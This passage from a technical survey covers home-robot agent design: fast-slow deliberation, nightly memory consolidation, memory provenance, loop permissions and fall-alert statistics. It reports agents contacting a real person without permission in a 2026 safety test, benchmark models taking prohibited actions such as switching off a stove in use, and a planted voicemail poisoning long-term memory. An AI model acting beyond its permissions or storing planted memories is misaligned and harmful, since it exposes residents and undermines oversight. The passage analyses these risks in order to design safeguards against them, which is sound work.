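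Unlike TypeGo, which deliberates all the time, the simulated robot in *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberates only some of the time. It has to find an object such as a bed or a television in a building it has never entered. A fast controller keeps a map and drives towards the most promising frontier, a boundary between explored and unexplored space. The controller also stores room types, objects and small images with their positions.

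A vision-language model checks every apparent sighting of the target object before the robot records it, and these checks have a separate call limit. Otherwise, the robot calls the model in only four situations: the robot is stuck, even the nearest frontier is far away, no frontiers are left, or exploration of the current floor has stalled and there are other known floors. When stuck, the robot first drops its current target and replans without calling the model. To choose among distant frontiers, the model first receives a text description of what the robot has seen near each one, and can then request images of at most two.

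Each deliberation can use up to three rounds of reasoning, and a whole run can use up to 20 calls, ten of which may include images. If a decision takes more than 180 s, the software switches off the model for the rest of the run. Whenever the model fails or the budget runs out, control returns to the fast controller. A late answer therefore can't leave the robot without a controller, but 180 s would be far too long in a home where someone was waiting for the robot to move out of the way.

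Lan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated runs and varied when the model chose the next frontier.

| When the model chooses the frontier | Success | Model calls per run | Time spent deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.35% | 1.49 | 5.7 s |
| Only if even the nearest is far away | 68.75% | 5.00 | 17.2 s |
| Always | 64.80% | 8.87 | 24.3 s |

Deliberating at every choice did no better than never deliberating. The two differed by only 11 runs out of 2,000, which could be chance, but both did clearly worse than deliberating selectively. Selective deliberation beat never deliberating over frontiers by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.05). One plausible explanation is that the robot can easily inspect a nearby frontier by driving there. Once the model has chosen a target, the robot also keeps to it until it arrives or the target expires, which stops it from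 wavering but makes the consequences of a bad choice worse.

On a second set of buildings, the full system succeeded in 47.29% of runs, compared with 44.5% for the best earlier method. The robot pauses while it deliberates, so this design saves time by calling the model rarely instead of running it while the robot moves.

### Auriga and the paused world

*Auriga Technical Report* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a general language model control robot arms without training on the task. Its three loops are nested, so each outer loop handles what the loop inside it can't resolve.

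| Loop | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stage loop | After each movement | Compares the gripper's position with the plan and stops the arm if it is too far off |
| Action loop | After each sequence of movements | The model reads a report with fresh images and decides whether to continue, try another way or look more closely |
| Belief loop | Throughout the task | The model updates a short list of assumptions, such as that the gripper is holding the mug |

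Before the arm moves, the model describes a whole sequence, such as approach, grasp, lift and release. The software computes the route, draws it on the camera image and warns of tight clearances. Once the model accepts this preview, the arm follows exactly that route. By default, it stops if a movement ends more than 1 cm or about 9 degrees from the intended position. The model can also insert checkpoints to get a new image before continuing.

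In one run, the arm's wrist hit the flap of a box, ended up 8.2 cm too high and pushed the box across the table. The check stopped the sequence. The model then had the arm put down the object it was packing and move the box back, and kept the wrists above the flaps from then on.

Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 attempts on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. A simpler control program reached 22.5% using the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but with the model set to reason less. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues let the model move objects directly, without an arm, and it succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. Much of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out decisions rather than making them.

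Removing individual parts had less clear effects. Successes fell from 42 to 36 out of 50 without the preview, and from 36 to 34 on another set of tasks without the check after each movement. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. Adding a forced pause after every important gripper action also seemed to hurt, with successes falling from 42 to 37.

The simulation pauses during each model call, so none of this is planning while acting. An attempt took an average of 18.8 minutes of real time and 47.5 model calls, or about 24 s per call including the simulated movements. In a real kitchen, the person may have put a hand where the preview showed free space by the time a call ends. The robot would have to compare the scene with the preview again just before moving and keep the obstacle loop running throughout. The stage check can't replace that loop because it measures the arm's position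 only at the end of a movement, when any collision would already have happened.

### The case for fewer layers

Each additional layer costs money, keeps information that can go out of date, and must pass its conclusions to another layer. If TypeGo's scheduler makes one model call every two seconds, it makes 43,200 calls a day, including while the person is asleep. Chen and colleagues suggest running S2's monitoring only when an event calls for it and leaving S1's queue alone while nothing has changed. The navigator's results support this, since the version that deliberated selectively made fewer calls and found more objects than the one that always deliberated.

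Plans can also become stale inside the system. In TypeGo, S1 queues steps derived from S2's list of subtasks, so when S2 revises the list, the queued steps may still follow the old version. ReAct avoids this because it has no queue, but it must wait before every step. For an errand in a quiet room, an extra 0.6 s per step may well be preferable to the bookkeeping needed to keep two plans consistent.

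Errors between layers are harder to see. In one test, Wang and colleagues let programs written by the model move the arm without previews or reports, and success fell from 30 out of 30 runs to 20. The arm stopped early during three of the programs' 120 actions, but every program involved still finished with a success code, one of them after issuing eight more actions. Three such stops can't account for all ten failed runs, but they show how a higher layer can keep planning from a movement that never finished. A supervisor needs to receive the measured result of an action as well as notice that the program has ended.

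Supervision also helps less as the layer below improves. Suppose a policy succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts. A supervisor rescues a share *r* of those that would have failed and spoils a share *b* of those that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

(1 − *s*)*r* − *s*·*b*

With *r* = 20% and *b* = 3%, the supervisor adds 10.8 percentage points to the success rate of a policy that succeeds 40% of the time, but subtracts 0.7 points if the policy succeeds 90% of the time. The gain falls to zero at a success rate of 87%. A careful supervisor can still help above that rate. On a set of short two-armed tasks, the full A²-MEAS raised the average success rate from 93.98% to 95.05%, so it must have spoiled very few attempts.

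Improving the policy can also raise the success rate more than adding a layer does. On the 100 household tasks, replacing a single policy with policies selected for each task raised A²-MEAS's success rate from 27.2% to 40.6%, and adding MetaBrain and the correction system raised it by another 4.8 points. On 50 simulated kitchen tasks, Auriga, which has no separately trained policy for contact with objects, succeeded in 73.2% of attempts. Two systems that used the same language model but relied on a trained policy for such contact succeeded in 59.2% and 56.4%. That policy succeeded in only 30% of attempts on its own, so the comparison is stronger evidence against using a weak lower layer than against using layers in general.

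The home robot's planning could therefore start with two layers: a fast controller that carries out skills, and one language model that plans a few steps ahead and reconsiders when a check fails or a person speaks. Ordinary program code can decide which errand uses the arm. A language-model scheduler becomes worthwhile once that choice depends on understanding the scene, for example when a visitor arrives while the robot is mopping the hall. Either way, the robot still needs the obstacle loop and the emergency stop.

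## Reflection and daily memory consolidation

The home robot's planner can find the person's glasses today, but unless the robot stores the result, it will search the same rooms again tomorrow. Reflection means reviewing past episodes to change memory, rules or skills. Unlike deliberation, it cannot help with the current errand, but it may improve later ones.

Reflection also differs from self-critique, in which a model checks its own draft or failed attempt and corrects it before going on. When the task ends, the correction is lost unless the software saves it. Researchers often use the same word for both, as *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) does.

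Retraining changes the model's numerical weights, while reflection changes files or databases that the model reads. A person can open such a file, correct a line or restore yesterday's copy, but removing one person's data from trained weights is much harder. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) points out that keeping the memory outside the model also lets the owner switch to a newer model without losing it.

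Consolidation, the part of reflection that reorganises stored memories, often runs at night, when nobody is there to request it, so it needs an automatic trigger.

### Scheduled wake-ups

Some products use "heartbeat" to mean a scheduled wake-up, a timed run that nobody requested. Engineers also use the word for a liveness signal, which only reports that a component works. A wake-up, however, starts the model, which may change files or send messages.

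Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, compared twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. They read the code, prompts and settings but didn't run the systems, so their findings concern design, not behaviour. In many of the projects, ordinary program code determines when the model runs, and the model then chooses what to do. The table includes four of their cases and Letta's current documentation.

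| System | What starts a background run | What the run can produce |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's dreaming (assistant) | A timer, at 3 am by default | Changes to long-term memory and a diary |
| Letta (both purposes) | A number of agent steps, or compaction | Changes to memory |
| Sentient (assistant) | The user has been idle long enough | Merged duplicates and resolved contradictions |
| pulse (companion) | A timer that restarts whenever the user is active | Exploration, creative work, a message or rest, and a note about the interval |
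| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | A period of silence from the user | A message to the user's phone, a diary entry, or nothing |

The companions often used the gap to write about their own day, while the assistants mainly revised what they had stored about the user. We can therefore infer little about what a system does at night from its timer alone. In dylan-heartbeat, almost any output goes to the user's phone unless the model produces a "no action" marker. The home robot's nightly run doesn't need to send its output to a phone. Whether reflection may send messages at all depends on what the system is authorized to do, not on when it runs.

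### One night's run, step by step

Suppose Tuesday's notes contain three searches for the glasses, all of which ended at the piano. The nurse also said she will come at nine from now on instead of ten, and the person told the robot not to enter her bedroom while she is asleep. The other notes are thousands of routine observations, mostly of an empty hall.

| Step | What the run does on Tuesday night |
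|---|---|
| 1. Select episodes | Picks the errands and conversations since the last run and skips the hours spent charging |
| 2. Merge duplicates | Turns the three searches into one entry that keeps all three times |
| 3. Resolve contradictions | Replaces ten with nine as the time of the nurse's visit, and keeps the old time with an end date |
| 4. Summarise | Writes "On Tuesday her glasses were on the piano" |
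| 5. Promote | Copies the nurse's new time and the bedroom instruction into long-term memory |
| 6. Archive | Moves the detailed notes to storage that the robot doesn't normally search |
| 7. Log | Records each addition, change and removal, with the notes it came from |

The run should resolve the contradiction before it summarises, or it might store that the nurse comes "at nine or ten". It should also save the new entries before archiving the old notes, in case the battery fails in between.

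Resolving contradictions is the hardest step because the newest statement isn't always the right one. If the nurse had meant only this Wednesday, the new time would need to expire on Thursday. For this reason, GAIA, one of the assistants in Feng and colleagues' study, instructs its model to keep temporary facts separate from lasting ones.

### eMEM's four tiers

*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a robot memory system in which every note has a text, a position, a time and a label for the program that produced it. A note passes through four tiers.

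| Tier | When a note enters it | What the robot can search |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Immediately | Nothing yet |
| Short-term | After five notes or 2 s | The full text |
| Long-term | When the task ends | The full text and a summary |
| Archived | One hour later by default, in a maintenance run | Only the summary |

At the end of a task, eMEM sorts the notes by time and starts a new group after any gap of more than 30 minutes. A language model then summarises each group. Notes made outside any task are grouped by place instead, so that notes from the kitchen and the bathroom get separate summaries.

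eMEM also keeps a permanent record of each object. It merges two sightings if their names are similar enough and the positions are within 5 m of each other, and it averages the coordinates. This suits a refrigerator. But if the robot sees the glasses on the piano and later on a table 4 m away, their average position is in the middle of the floor.

The archive keeps the searchable memory small. At one note every two seconds for 16 hours a day, the home robot would collect 28,800 notes a day and reach 100,000 in three and a half days. Storage would be manageable, at about 23 GiB a year based on measured file sizes, but search is a bigger problem. In Rasheed and Kabtoul's tests, the default search returned 89% of the ten closest matches among 1,000 notes, but only 6% among 100,000. They used random data, which is probably harder to search than real descriptions.

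The one-hour default wouldn't work with a nightly run, because the text of the breakfast conversation would be gone long before 3 am. Rasheed and Kabtoul mention that a deployment might wait days before archiving, and the home robot should wait that long too.

### Dreaming in OpenClaw and Letta

OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes three phases of memory consolidation, which OpenClaw calls dreaming. The light phase collects recent notes and conversations and removes duplicates. The REM phase looks for recurring themes. Only the deep phase can change the long-term memory file. An older version of the documentation listed dreaming as off by default, but the current version lists it as on.

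The deep phase first scores each candidate. Relevance counts for 30% of the score, frequency for 24%, the variety of searches that found the candidate for 15%, recency for 15%, recurrence over several days for 10%, and richness of concepts for 6%. A candidate must also reach a minimum number of recalls and of different searches. A language model without tools then decides whether to add each remaining candidate, merge it with an old entry, or use it to replace one.

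The model returns only these decisions, and code assembles the new file from the sourced entries. The code rejects the new file if it removes more than a quarter of the old entries, omits a source reference or is too long. OpenClaw saves the previous version before any change and lists highlights of the changes in a diary the user can read.

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, keeps each agent's memory in files under version control, which stores every saved version. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes background agents that review recent conversations and update these files without interrupting the main agent. Letta says an earlier design ran every five steps by default, so this kind of consolidation need not be daily. The user can also have the agent review proposed changes before they take effect, but the user isn't asked to approve them.

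### Evidence that offline work helps

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested whether a model can usefully think about a situation before anyone asks a question. They split mathematics problems into a context *c* and a question *q*. In the offline phase, the model saw only the context and rewrote it with inferences that might be useful later:

*c*′ = *S*(*c*)

When the question arrived, the model answered it from the prepared context, *a* = *T*(*q*, *c*′), with a much lower limit on reasoning. On a set of school problems and a set of 60 competition problems, it reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time. More offline work raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems.

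The ordinary method did slightly better on the school problems with the largest reasoning budgets, and OpenAI's o1 model gained little on the competition problems. Ten parallel offline drafts were generally worse than five. Questions that were easy to predict from the context benefited most.

Lin and colleagues also report that preparation cut the average cost per question by up to 2.5 times when ten questions shared a context. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and reduces each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. With a waiting token priced at 10 units, an ordinary answer costs 10,000 units. With preparation, the cost per answer is

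20,000/*N* + 2,000

where *N* is the number of questions. For ten questions this is 4,000 units, a saving of 2.5 times, but for one question it is 22,000, more than twice the ordinary cost. If all tokens cost the same, preparation more than doubles the cost even with ten questions.

The experiment supports thinking ahead about a fixed text, but it didn't test whether an agent can merge and delete memories over months without losing something important. OpenClaw cites the paper as an influence on dreaming, but adopting the idea doesn't replicate the result. Several of the paper's authors work at Letta, which sells software based on it.

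Rasheed and Kabtoul tested memory over longer periods, though only in simulation. A robot toured 20 houses, and a language model then used eMEM to answer 988 questions, such as which of two houses contained a wine bottle. Another language model graded the answers. eMEM scored 80.8 out of 100, but almost half the questions came from one test of retention, on which it did best. If all eight tests count equally, the score is 76.0.

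In the retention test, eMEM recognised objects it had seen about as well after a simulated year as after an hour, even though the maintenance runs had archived the original notes. It also wrongly answered yes to about 15.5% of questions about objects that weren't there. The results are good evidence that the system retained simple facts about distinctive objects. The houses didn't change during the year, so the test gives little evidence of how well eMEM would work in a home where people move things.

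On a smaller set of questions, eMEM scored 80.7, compared with 61.6 for plain search by meaning and time and 72.6 for a simpler stream of memories. None of these comparisons removed only consolidation, so the gains could come from better search. In fact, removing exact-word matching but keeping consolidation cut the score to 68.7.

Evidence about reflection itself is mostly second-hand. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated characters in a town became repetitive within two simulated days when researchers removed their reflection component. The paper gives no measurements of this effect.

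### A summary that drops a safety instruction

Du describes how repeated summaries lose rare details. In his hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 conversations a day, and a user says once that the agent must never call a company's live database directly. After three rounds of summarising in a week, the instruction may be gone. Compaction apparently caused a similar loss in the OpenClaw inbox incident.

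If each nightly summary has a 99% chance of keeping an instruction, and the nights are independent, the instruction has less than a 3% chance of surviving a year. OpenClaw reduces this risk by keeping old entries word for word unless it merges or replaces them. Its limit of removing a quarter of the entries per rewrite prevents a disastrous loss in one night, but not the loss of one line out of forty. Because the limit applies to each rewrite separately, seven successive nights at the limit would leave only 13% of the original entries.

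Scoring can keep an instruction from being stored at all if a person gives it only once. Frequency, variety of searches and recurrence make up 49% of OpenClaw's score, so it could miss a single instruction that the robot mustn't enter a person's bedroom while she sleeps. Summaries weighted by duration have the same weakness. Rasheed and Kabtoul acknowledge that a robot that spends 20 minutes in a kitchen and 30 seconds looking into a bathroom may store a summary that mentions only the kitchen.

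To protect the instruction, the robot stores it in the person's exact words, in a file that the nightly run can read but not change, and program code adds it to every context. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend "pinning" safety instructions in this way, and Du recommends keeping the raw records outside the summaries. The model may still fail to follow the instruction, so in the bedroom example it would be safer if the navigation software also blocked the route.

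Protected records can also become outdated. The instruction "Don't let me lift anything" may be right for six weeks after an operation but wrong a year later. Such entries need a review date, when a person decides whether they still apply.

### Planted and mistaken memories

A false statement in one conversation usually affects only that conversation, but in long-term memory it can affect every later decision that uses it. Suppose a stranger leaves a voicemail saying that the daughter has a new phone number. If the nightly run saves the number to long-term memory, the robot may later send the stranger messages about the person's health. An honest mistake, such as a misheard digit, could also send those messages to the wrong person.

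Wibowo and Polyzos therefore treat memory as a trust boundary, where software checks information before letting it in. The main tool is provenance, a record of where each entry came from. Before OpenClaw's model sees any candidates, code removes any that came from untrusted sources. Dreaming also ignores conversations from scheduled runs and strips out recalled memories, so an entry can't gain support merely because the agent repeated it.

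The projects differ in what they accept as evidence about the user. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA's prompts exclude the assistant's own claims so that its guesses aren't stored as facts. This rule is only an instruction to the model, whereas OpenClaw enforces its filter in code. The companion app Miru stores impressions that the model forms from conversations and that the user never confirms.

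Recording a statement's provenance can't reveal a trusted person's mistake. A person may mistakenly say that she has taken her tablets, so the robot should store "She said at 8:10 that she had taken them" rather than "She took them".

If a false entry gets in, OpenClaw's saved copies and Letta's version history allow rollback to an earlier version. But if the daughter discovers the wrong number after ten days, restoring the whole file would also delete ten days of good entries. If each entry has a source reference, a program can remove only those that came from the voicemail. This works only while the original still exists, so archiving that deletes the text, as eMEM's does, makes errors harder to trace. Rollback can't recall messages that the robot has already sent.

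Deleting an entry may not erase it. According to Feng and colleagues, pulse and GAIA keep replaced facts alongside the current ones, and Leon permanently removes deleted records only after a retention period. Keeping old records helps with recovery, but a user who asks the agent to forget something may reasonably expect it to be gone.

### A rule learned from one bad day

A person with a migraine refuses her walk and both cups of tea, and tells the robot to stop reminding her about things. That night's memory consolidation might record that she dislikes reminders in general. Checking the source of the notes wouldn't catch this error, because every note is genuine and comes from the right person.

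Miteski proposes a probation buffer that holds new information before it can change established memory. A scheduled run compares the entries in the buffer with one another and with existing memory. A single entry that contradicts an old belief stays in the buffer, but three such entries that support each other can overturn the belief. Miteski reports no test results for this design.

Suppose a misleading lesson has a 5% chance of appearing on any given day. Over two weeks, it has a 51% chance of appearing at least once but only a 3% chance of appearing on at least three days. A real habit that shows up every other day would meet the three-day requirement after six days on average. As with sensor readings, the calculation assumes independence, but a week of flu could easily produce seven bad days in a row. Three entries planted by the same stranger aren't independent either, so the buffer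 should count separate sources as well as separate days.

How long the robot waits before acting on new information should depend on how much harm would result from acting on it if it is false, and from waiting if it is true. The robot must act on "I'm allergic to penicillin" after hearing it once. But it should not stop the medicine reminders without confirmation from the person or her daughter, however many bad days there have been.

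Miteski also suggests auditing the most influential entries by suspending them, repeating old queries and checking whether the answers get worse. This could expose a false rule about tea, but it would be a poor test of a protected record about what to do in a fire, because no ordinary query depends on that record.

### A reflex proposed overnight

Suppose the gripper has caught the person's sleeve twice this week. The nightly run proposes a new reflex that opens the gripper if something suddenly pulls it sideways. This would have freed the sleeve both times, but it would also make the robot drop a pan of soup if someone bumped into it.

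The nightly run should be able to write the proposal, including the condition, the response and the episodes behind it, but should not be able to add it to the list of active reflexes. The manufacturer can then replay recorded sensor data to see when the reflex would have triggered. Replay can't show what would have happened after that, so the manufacturer also has to test the response on a real robot, using full pans and a dummy wearing sleeves.

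After that, the reflex could run in the home without controlling the gripper and only record when it would have opened the gripper. OpenClaw has a similar test scenario for memories, in which an agent compares answers with and without a candidate memory and writes a report. This test isn't part of the product's normal operation.

A trial in one home would prove little. If the robot works ten hours a day for 30 days without a wrong trigger, we can be about 95% confident that the rate of wrong triggers is below one in 100 hours, but the gripper might still open wrongly about every ten days. A thousand robots could lower that limit to one in 100,000 hours in the same month, so the manufacturer can test the reflex much better than the family can.

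The manufacturer's safety engineers should therefore approve any reflex that changes force, speed or grip. The person, or someone she has chosen, should decide whether to allow it in her home. A second review by the same model, as in Letta's option for memory updates, can catch careless errors. It shouldn't count as approval, because the model may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the proposal.

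Requiring this procedure for every small adjustment would make the robot slow to adapt. The manufacturer could approve certain reflexes in advance with fixed limits, such as slowing down near a pet, with the trigger distance adjustable between 0.5 and 2 m. The nightly run could then suggest 1.5 m for a nervous cat, and the person could accept or refuse the change the next morning.

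## Which loop may act, and which may contact people

The home robot's nightly run may propose a new reflex but may not install it. This is a limit on its authority, which is what a loop is permitted and technically able to do. Authority is separate from speed, priority and competence. The obstacle loop runs fifty times a second but has no access to the phone. Priority determines which of two permitted commands goes first, so braking comes before driving, but it gives a loop no new powers. A language model may be better than any fixed rule at detecting whether the resident is hurt, but letting it call an ambulance on its own can still be unwise.

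Software agents can run the same model with different permissions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. In planning mode it has tools that only read, and in normal mode it can also change files and run commands. Its helper agents are built from the same code as the main agent, but each receives only the tools on its own list.

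Hiding a tool only partly limits an agent, because one that can run any command on a computer could send an email without an email tool. In a 2026 UK AI Security Institute test, agents contacted a real person without permission. An instruction in the prompt is too weak, so a loop that is not allowed to make phone calls should not have the password for the phone account.

### The powers of each loop

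The table shows one reasonable way to divide powers among the home robot's loops. It adds a loop, the fall routine, which is a short fixed program. Once a minute the routine checks for signs of a fall, and it can ask recorded questions and call the numbers on a fixed list. The routine runs on the robot itself, has its own mobile phone connection and doesn't use a language model. The emergency stop has no row because a person operates it.

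| Loop | Stop | Move | Speak to the resident | Message family | Call emergency services | Spend money | Write memory | Change rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Yes | As commanded | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Touch and obstacle reflexes | Yes | Back off up to 5 cm | Warning tone | No | No | No | Event log | No |
| Fall routine | Yes | No | Recorded questions | Recorded message | Yes, after asking her | No | Event log | No |
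| Deliberation | Yes | Through approved skills | Yes | Agreed people and topics | At her request, or after checking | Up to a limit | Notes with sources | Only preferences she confirms |
| Nightly consolidation | No | No | Leaves a question for the morning | No | No | No | Yes, except protected entries | Proposes only |

Several of these cells are open to dispute.

If the robot's bumper is pressing on the resident's foot, stopping keeps the pressure on, so the reflex is allowed to move the robot back a few centimetres. A longer retreat, like the half metre in the TypeGo example, could hit somebody behind the robot.

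**Deliberation and emergency calls.** The planner needs to be able to call for help, for example when a pan catches fire while the resident is out. The phone program can require a fresh camera image or the resident's own request before it places the call. Requiring an image makes the planner get a current view first, but it may still misinterpret what the image shows.

A limit of €5 per purchase still lets a faulty planner in the deliberation loop spend €2,000 in 400 purchases. The payment program should therefore enforce a monthly spending limit, keep its own running total, and allow purchases only from approved shops.

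**Deliberation and memory.** The planner has to save an urgent fact, such as an allergy, without waiting for the nightly run. It may therefore add notes with their source, but neither the planner nor the nightly run may change protected entries.

**Deliberation and rules.** The resident should be able to change how the robot behaves by talking to it, because it is her home. But the voice might belong to a visitor or the television, so she can confirm a change of preference on a screen, and the planner has no access to speed limits, force limits or the emergency contact list.

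The nightly consolidation run works from old records, so nothing it finds requires the robot to brake at that moment. If it finds that the robot has bumped into the person it helps three times this week, it can propose a lower speed. Even a cautious change can do harm, for example if a slower robot brings medicine late.

### A fall at 3 a.m. and a slow loss of appetite

In much of the table, fast loops may only make the system safer, and slow loops may only propose. This principle works well for movement, where stopping is usually safer, but less well for contact with people.

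Suppose the resident falls on the way to the bathroom at 3 a.m. while the planner is offline because the home's internet connection has failed. The reflexes keep the robot from running into her, but if the planner is the only loop allowed to call, she lies on the floor until the nurse comes at nine. If the fall routine may also call, its call goes out within about two minutes of the fall, because it checks once a minute and asks her twice, waiting 30 seconds for an answer each time.

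It is hard to say whether such a call makes the system "safer". It probably helps the resident, but if the alarm is false, the ambulance crew may break open her door, and another patient may wait longer. A more precise rule would always let fast loops reduce the robot's motion, but require separate permission for each other kind of action, with fixed triggers and limits. The fall routine has permission to play a few recorded sentences and call a few phone numbers.

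The second case develops over weeks. Suppose the resident normally finishes 80% of her meals. On any one day, she has a 10% chance of finishing at most one of her three meals, so one such day is little evidence of a decline. If her appetite hasn't changed and the meals are independent, the chance that she finishes 24 or fewer of the 42 meals in two weeks is only about 1 in 1,600. No loop except the nightly run can detect the decline, because only the nightly run compares whole weeks.

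Under the principle, the nightly run may propose telling somebody, but the proposal needs a recipient and a date, because it is useless in a file that nobody opens. The next morning, the planner can mention the meals to the resident and ask whether it should tell the nurse. A delay of a few hours does little harm here, so the 3 a.m. run doesn't need access to the phone.

### False calls and missed falls

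The fall routine makes 525,600 checks a year. Assume one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the resident falls twice a year, and the routine detects 95% of falls. Also assume that asking her first removes 98% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones, for instance because she says she is fine when she isn't.

| Per year | Call at every alarm | Ask her first |
|---|---|---|
| False calls | 52.6 | 1.05 |
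| Calls about real falls | 1.9 | 1.71 |
| Share of calls that are real | 3.5% | 62% |
| Falls without a call | 0.1 | 0.29 |

If it didn't ask first, a system whose detector gives a false alarm in only one of 10,000 checks would still send an ambulance for nothing about once a week. Asking helps more than improving the detector. If the detector gave a tenth as many false alarms but the system didn't ask, 27% of the calls would be real.

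But asking almost triples the number of missed falls, from one every ten years to one about every three and a half years. In 1,000 such homes, asking would prevent about 51,500 false calls a year but leave 190 more falls unreported, or one for every 271 false calls prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on which falls go unreported. A missed call matters little if the resident got up by herself and said so, but it could kill her if she hit her head and answered "I'm fine" in confusion.

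If she doesn't answer, the routine should therefore place a call. If she says "I'm fine", it should check a few minutes later whether she has got up. If this check recovered half of the lost alarms, missed falls would drop from 0.29 to about 0.2 a year.

Asking questions has drawbacks too. If false alarms are spread evenly over the day, about 18 a year come during eight hours of sleep. If she has taken out her hearing aids and doesn't wake, the robot gets no answer and makes an unnecessary call. False alarms also come in bursts, so a heap of bedding that resembles a person could make the robot ask six times in one night, and she might well switch it off.

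A useful middle stage is to call the resident's daughter and give her two minutes to answer before the routine calls the emergency services. If the routine questions the resident first, about 2.8 alarms a year would reach the daughter, few enough for her to take seriously. If all 54 reached her, she would probably start to ignore them. For most falls, the difference between two minutes and four probably matters much less than the difference between four minutes and six hours. But a two-minute delay is dangerous for someone who is bleeding heavily, so a call for help from the resident herself should skip this stage.

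### Wrongful and missed interventions in HomeLoop

The calculation assumes a fixed routine. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that can process images make good decisions about when to intervene. They simulated a house with networked devices, cameras and a humanoid robot on wheels, and had six models attempt each of 20 tasks twice. The same alert could have different causes, so a smoke alarm could mean an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The model had to switch off the stove and call emergency services if there was a fire, but do neither for ordinary cooking.

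The models failed in 122 of 240 runs. In 42 of the failures they did something the task prohibited, and in 16 they omitted a required intervention. The most common problem, in 59 runs, was that an object or part of the house ended up in the wrong state. The last two columns below show how often each model passed the two fall tasks. To pass, it had to see the resident and call emergency services only if the fall was real.

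| Model | Failed runs with a prohibited action | Failed runs with a missed intervention | Real fall passed | False fall alert passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Luna 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

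These results support deciding a model's authority to act or contact people separately from its competence. Astra had the highest overall score, passing 12 of 20 tasks in each round, but it also interfered wrongly in eight runs, so selecting a model by overall score would lead to unnecessary calls. Selecting one for restraint would leave real falls unreported, since Gemma never interfered wrongly in the main house but made only one of 20 required emergency calls across all its runs there.

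Whether Gemma avoided prohibited actions also depended on the house. When ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma in ten other homes, it took prohibited actions in 15 of 174 runs. In seven of the eight homes where they tested the cooking task, Gemma switched off the stove while the resident was using it.

Many of the wrongful interventions came too early. Astra, Gemini and Luna issued 40 commands to switch off the stove or the water after a hazard alarm, 39 of them before looking at any image and usually within one simulated second. The other three models took 17 to 25 seconds because they looked first. In the overheating task, where the oil caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm, that delay would still leave more than two minutes before the fire. A burst hose allows less time, because at 40 litres a minute it reaches the task's limit of 60 litres in 90 seconds.

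The simulation paused while the models computed their answers, so these times are too favourable. When ElMallah and colleagues replayed the runs with the recorded delays, one of Qwen's runs exceeded the leak limit.

Limiting what an agent can do can prevent misuse. Without access to the networked devices, Astra passed both runs of a task with a harmless spill because it could no longer shut off the water main. The same restriction didn't help in two smoke tasks. But without the robot, Astra had one less way to look at the scene, and it called emergency services for an overheating pan as well as for a fire.

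A cold omelette and an unreported fire both count as one failed run, so the ratio of 42 to 16 doesn't show that overreaction does more harm. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences differ. A home robot could reasonably be allowed to switch off a smoking stove when it sees nobody there, but it should need stronger evidence to call the fire brigade. Two runs per task are also too few to show much about how reliably any one model handles falls.

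### Permission to look and permission to tell

A loop needs separate permission to contact people because, unlike braking, contact affects people outside the robot's task. A message reveals something about the resident that can't be taken back. It also takes up the time of her daughter or an ambulance crew, who never agreed to respond to weekly false alarms.

Protecting privacy can make contact decisions worse. When ElMallah and colleagues replaced camera images with lists of detected objects and postures, Astra passed 9 tasks instead of 12. It also called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed, which would have brought strangers into her bedroom. The list gave her posture but not what she was lying on.

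HomeLoop quantifies this conflict with a penalty of 11 units for taking an image from a camera that normally blocks its picture and 42 units for messaging emergency services. With those penalties, looking is worthwhile if it prevents a false call more than about a quarter of the time. In the fall calculation, over 96% of unchecked alarms were false, so looking would be clearly worthwhile. However, the benchmark's designers chose these penalties. The resident may refuse a camera in the bathroom whatever the penalties are, and that should be her decision.

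One compromise is for the robot to use its camera only after an alarm. ElMallah and colleagues describe an earlier system in which an alert from a wearable sensor sends a robot to check by camera whether the wearer has fallen or is just asleep before it calls anyone. This avoids constant filming, but it can conflict with the resident's other wishes, such as keeping the robot out of her bedroom while she sleeps. She should decide in advance whether a fall alert from the bedroom is an exception, since nobody can ask her once she is unconscious.

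Her consent should specify who may be contacted and about what. Permission to phone her daughter about a fall doesn't cover telling the daughter about missed meals or a bottle of gin. The message can be brief. "Your mother may have fallen and isn't answering" is enough to bring help, without a photograph of her on the floor.

If the resident refuses the planner's offer to tell the nurse about her meals, the robot should normally accept that. But depression or dementia can reduce a person's appetite and also affect her judgement about it. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) notes that caregivers may need to support consent when a person has a cognitive impairment. While she is well, the resident could also agree that the robot will tell the nurse if she loses more than 5% of her weight in a month, even if she objects at the time.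 Her daughter shouldn't set these rules alone, because the daughter may want to know more than her mother wants to share.

### Who proposes and who dispatches

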